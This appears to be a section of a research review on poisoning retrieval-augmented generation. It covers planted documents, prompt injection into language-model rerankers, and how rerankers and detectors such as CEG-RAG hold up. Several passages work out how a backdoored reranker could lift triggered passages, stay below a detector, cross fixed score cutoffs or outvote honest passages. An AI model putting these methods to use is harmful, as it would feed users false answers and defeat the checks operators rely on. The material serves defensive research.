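A reranker also hinders attackers who only add documents. Qian (2026) measured this effect in *SilentRetrieval* by planting one document for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions in a collection of 361,000 passages. The attack starts from the passage that the retriever ranks highest, changes some of its words while keeping it easy to retrieve, then has a language model add a fluent sentence with a false answer. The target model, Llama-2-7B, read the top five passages, and GPT-4 judged whether its reply endorsed the false answer.

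Without a reranker, the document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions. Adding a cross-encoder with 22 million parameters reduced this to 73.2%. Rerankers with 33 million and 220 million parameters reduced it to 68.9% and 68.4%. The difference between those two is too small to mean much, so most of the benefit of a larger reranker came from the increase from 22 to 33 million parameters. The rerankers must have received more than ten passages, because reordering ten passages can't change which ten they are.

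The five passages that Llama-2 actually read explain the effect on answers:

| Pipeline | Planted document in top 5 | Answer endorses it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 57.5% | 0.75 |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| Dense and BM25 retrieval | 68.1% | 52.3% | 0.77 |
| Dense and BM25 retrieval, and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 0.76 |

The last column gives the estimated chance that the answer follows once the model has read the document, and this chance barely changes. The reranker protected the model by keeping the document out of the prompt, but it did not change how the model treated the documents that got in.

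The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of a backdoored reranker. If a trigger placed the document first whenever the retriever found it, and the retriever found it at least 84.6% of the time, then at least 0.846 × 0.75, or 63%, of the answers would endorse the false claim. The rate was 46.8% with the sound reranker. The backdoor adds relatively little here because the document is already good enough to pass the sound reranker.

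In one of Qian's control tests, he planted the document without the false claim, and GPT-4 still counted 21.3% of the answers as endorsing that claim. The rate was lower, at 14.7%, when he added the claim to a passage whose wording he hadn't optimised. Some of the successes may therefore not have been caused by the planted claim, which would make the ratio of 0.75 too high.

An attacker who knows about the reranker can adapt the attack to it. Qian added a cross-encoder's score to the quantity that the attack maximises, and the document's share of top-ten places recovered from 73.2% to 79.4%. Preparing a document took 42 minutes instead of 15. The attack used the same family of reranker as the defence, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar model.

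Nie and colleagues found a much steeper fall for older attacks. They tested three, called PoisonedRAG, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, and a new one of their own, CRCP. These are the success rates with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, where success means that the answer matches the attacker's:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
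| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Across three datasets and six language models, the older attacks fell from between 84% and 96% to between 12% and 37%, while CRCP stayed above 88%. The comparison adds chunking as well as a reranker, and cutting documents into chunks before indexing them can weaken an attack by itself. When Nie and colleagues cut documents into 128-character chunks, the best chunk kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the query, compared with about 70% for 512-character chunks. They don't report a pipeline with chunking and no reranker, so the reranker's share of the fall is unknown.

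CRCP writes passages in which every chunk makes sense alone and answers the question. It also optimises them against a cross-encoder of the same type as the victim's. When Nie and colleagues left out the reranker's score, the success rate with GPT-4o dropped from 92.2% to 55.8%. It was lower still, at 43.4%, when they left out the term that keeps each chunk close to the query's meaning. They nevertheless say that removing the reranker's score does the most damage, which doesn't match their figures.

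PoisonedRAG succeeds 88% of the time in the retriever-only test of Nie and colleagues but only 48% of the time in Qian's. Qian planted one document per question and asked GPT-4 to judge the answer, whereas the original PoisonedRAG study used five documents and counted any reply that contained the target phrase. Such differences make success rates hard to compare across studies, so the change within one study after adding a reranker is more informative.

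*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion. Reranking strongly weakened earlier attacks, but a new attack overcame much of this protection by using convincing documents with very small changes to help them past the reranker. It outperformed existing attacks across several datasets, language models and rerankers, and could work with a single planted document.

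### Text that sways a language-model reranker

A reranker that is itself a language model receives its instructions and the documents in one prompt. An attacker can therefore also influence it through the text of a document, by arguing for a high ranking or trying to override the task, without changing the training data or the weights. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, mentioned earlier, is one of several recent studies of such attacks.

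In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product searches to test seven attacks. BM25 or a dense retriever found ten products, a listwise reranker passed on the best five, and a language model recommended three. Qwen3-8B, an open model they chose partly because it is easy to attack, did both the reranking and the recommending. In the tests described here, the attacker edited the product that the reranker had originally put last, which would not have reached the recommendation step without an attack.

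The BM25 results give measured values for the chain of probabilities. The "kept" and "recommended" columns show conditional rates calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Retrieved | Kept, if retrieved | Recommended, if read | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, added reasoning | 91.0% | 69% | 77% | 48.0% |
| CORE, added review | 89.5% | 68% | 76% | 46.5% |
| TAP | 89.5% | 45% | 98% | 39.5% |
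| Fixed override text | 50.5% | 31% | 77% | 12.0% |
| Three token-search attacks, average | 72.8% | 4% | 50% | 1.3% |
| All seven, average | 77.0% | 35% | 80% | 21.4% |

CORE and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the added text until it works. The token-search attacks look for strings of tokens that push the target model towards the desired output, and these strings often make no sense to a reader. The override attack adds the same instruction to every product, whatever the query.

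The reranker's decision varies far more than the other two steps, from 4% to 69%. The 50% figure for token-search attacks is based on only 16 products that got through, eight of which the model recommended. The recommendation rates are also less impressive than they look, because the model picks three products out of five and would recommend a randomly chosen product 60% of the time.

If a backdoor raised the "kept" rate to 97% and nothing else changed, the better CORE attack would succeed 68% of the time instead of 48%, and the success rate of the token-search attacks would rise from 1.3% to about 35%. As in Qian's experiment, a backdoor would add little to documents that a sound reranker would already keep but greatly help those it would drop.

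Added text can also hurt retrieval. The fixed override was the strongest attack when Yin and colleagues guaranteed the product a place in the candidate set. When the retriever had to find the edited product, the override lost half of those places with BM25 and about a third with the dense retriever, because the extra text diluted the match with the query. CORE's reasoning version lost few places because it repeats the query's words. A backdoor's trigger can be as short as one token, which should hardly affect retrieval, although Tong and colleagues didn't test this.

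A reranker can help an injected document. With the ten candidates fixed, putting a reranker before the final model raised the success of the seven attacks by 16.5 points on average, because it moved the edited product up. Passing only the top five candidates to the final model reduced that gain by 4.6 points. The reranker ranked edited products higher when they were near the end of its input, while the final model was more likely to recommend those near the beginning. A triggered reranker that puts a passage first would therefore place it where this model is most easily influenced.

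Injected text is visible to anyone who reads the document, and a filter can be trained to detect it. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a small detector on attacks against 104 queries, and on new queries it caught about 95% of edited products. When one product in ten was edited, 29% of the products it flagged were clean, which means it wrongly flagged about 4% of all clean products. At that rate, a system that passes 20 documents to the model would lose roughly one good document per search. The test also used the same seven attacks as the training data. Nothing in that training would lead the detector to flag a backdoor trigger that consists of an ordinary word.

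### Defences that trust the reranker

Some defences use the reranker as a detector. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cross-Encoder Guardian RAG (CEG-RAG), which reads a cross-encoder's internal activations as it scores the retrieved chunks. A second model is trained on these activations to detect whether the set contains poison and which chunks are responsible. The system then replaces the suspicious chunks before passing the set to the language model.

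On MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, this method detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88% of the bad chunks, with very few false alarms. It reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that worked 80% of the time would work about 9% of the time. Moradi and colleagues also found that the method remained effective across different reranker configurations.

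The design assumes that the attacker can poison the documents but not the reranker. An attacker who trains the reranker also shapes its activations. Suppose, for simplicity, that the detector uses a single number from them, usually about 0.2 for clean chunks and 0.8 for poisoned ones, and flags anything above 0.5. The attacker could train the reranker to give a chunk with the trigger a high relevance score while keeping the number at 0.2. The chunk would then reach the language model without being flagged. This training method resembles the distillation in BadCS.

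The attacker could also use the detector to remove honest documents. If a trigger in the query made the activations for a rival's chunks look like 0.8, the system would remove those chunks. However, a crude backdoor might leave activations unlike any the detector has seen, which could expose it. The spectral tests on code search models mostly failed to find such traces, but they looked for poisoned training examples rather than checking passages at search time.

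A defence that filters passages at a fixed reranker score has a similar weakness. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that a fixed threshold can fail even when nobody has tampered with the detector. They padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. Their own detector still separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.953, but the scores had shifted so much that, at the threshold in use, it went from missing no poisoned documents to missing 98.6%. To get past a fixed reranker cutoff, a backdoor would only need to shift the scores of triggered passages across it.

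Kumar and Sahaym also give a reason to be careful with published detection rates. The released code for PoisonedRAG puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted passage, and at least eight of the 21 defence evaluations they surveyed used such passages. When they deleted the question, the retriever still found 93% of the passages, but the published filter RAGuard missed 76% of the poison, up from 19%. CEG-RAG isn't among the 21, so the survey doesn't show whether its results depend on a similar clue.

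Voting among passages is a defense that relies less on scores. Qian had the language model answer from each of the five passages separately and took the majority answer, which reduced the attack's success from 57.5% to 38.2% in a pipeline without a reranker. A single planted document is easy to outvote, but if an attacker puts a trigger in three passages and a backdoored reranker lifts all three into the top five, they form a majority.

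An operator could run the detector on one reranker and rank with another, so that the check doesn't rely on output from the model being checked. The attacker would then have to corrupt both, which is a real obstacle only if separate developers built them using separate data.
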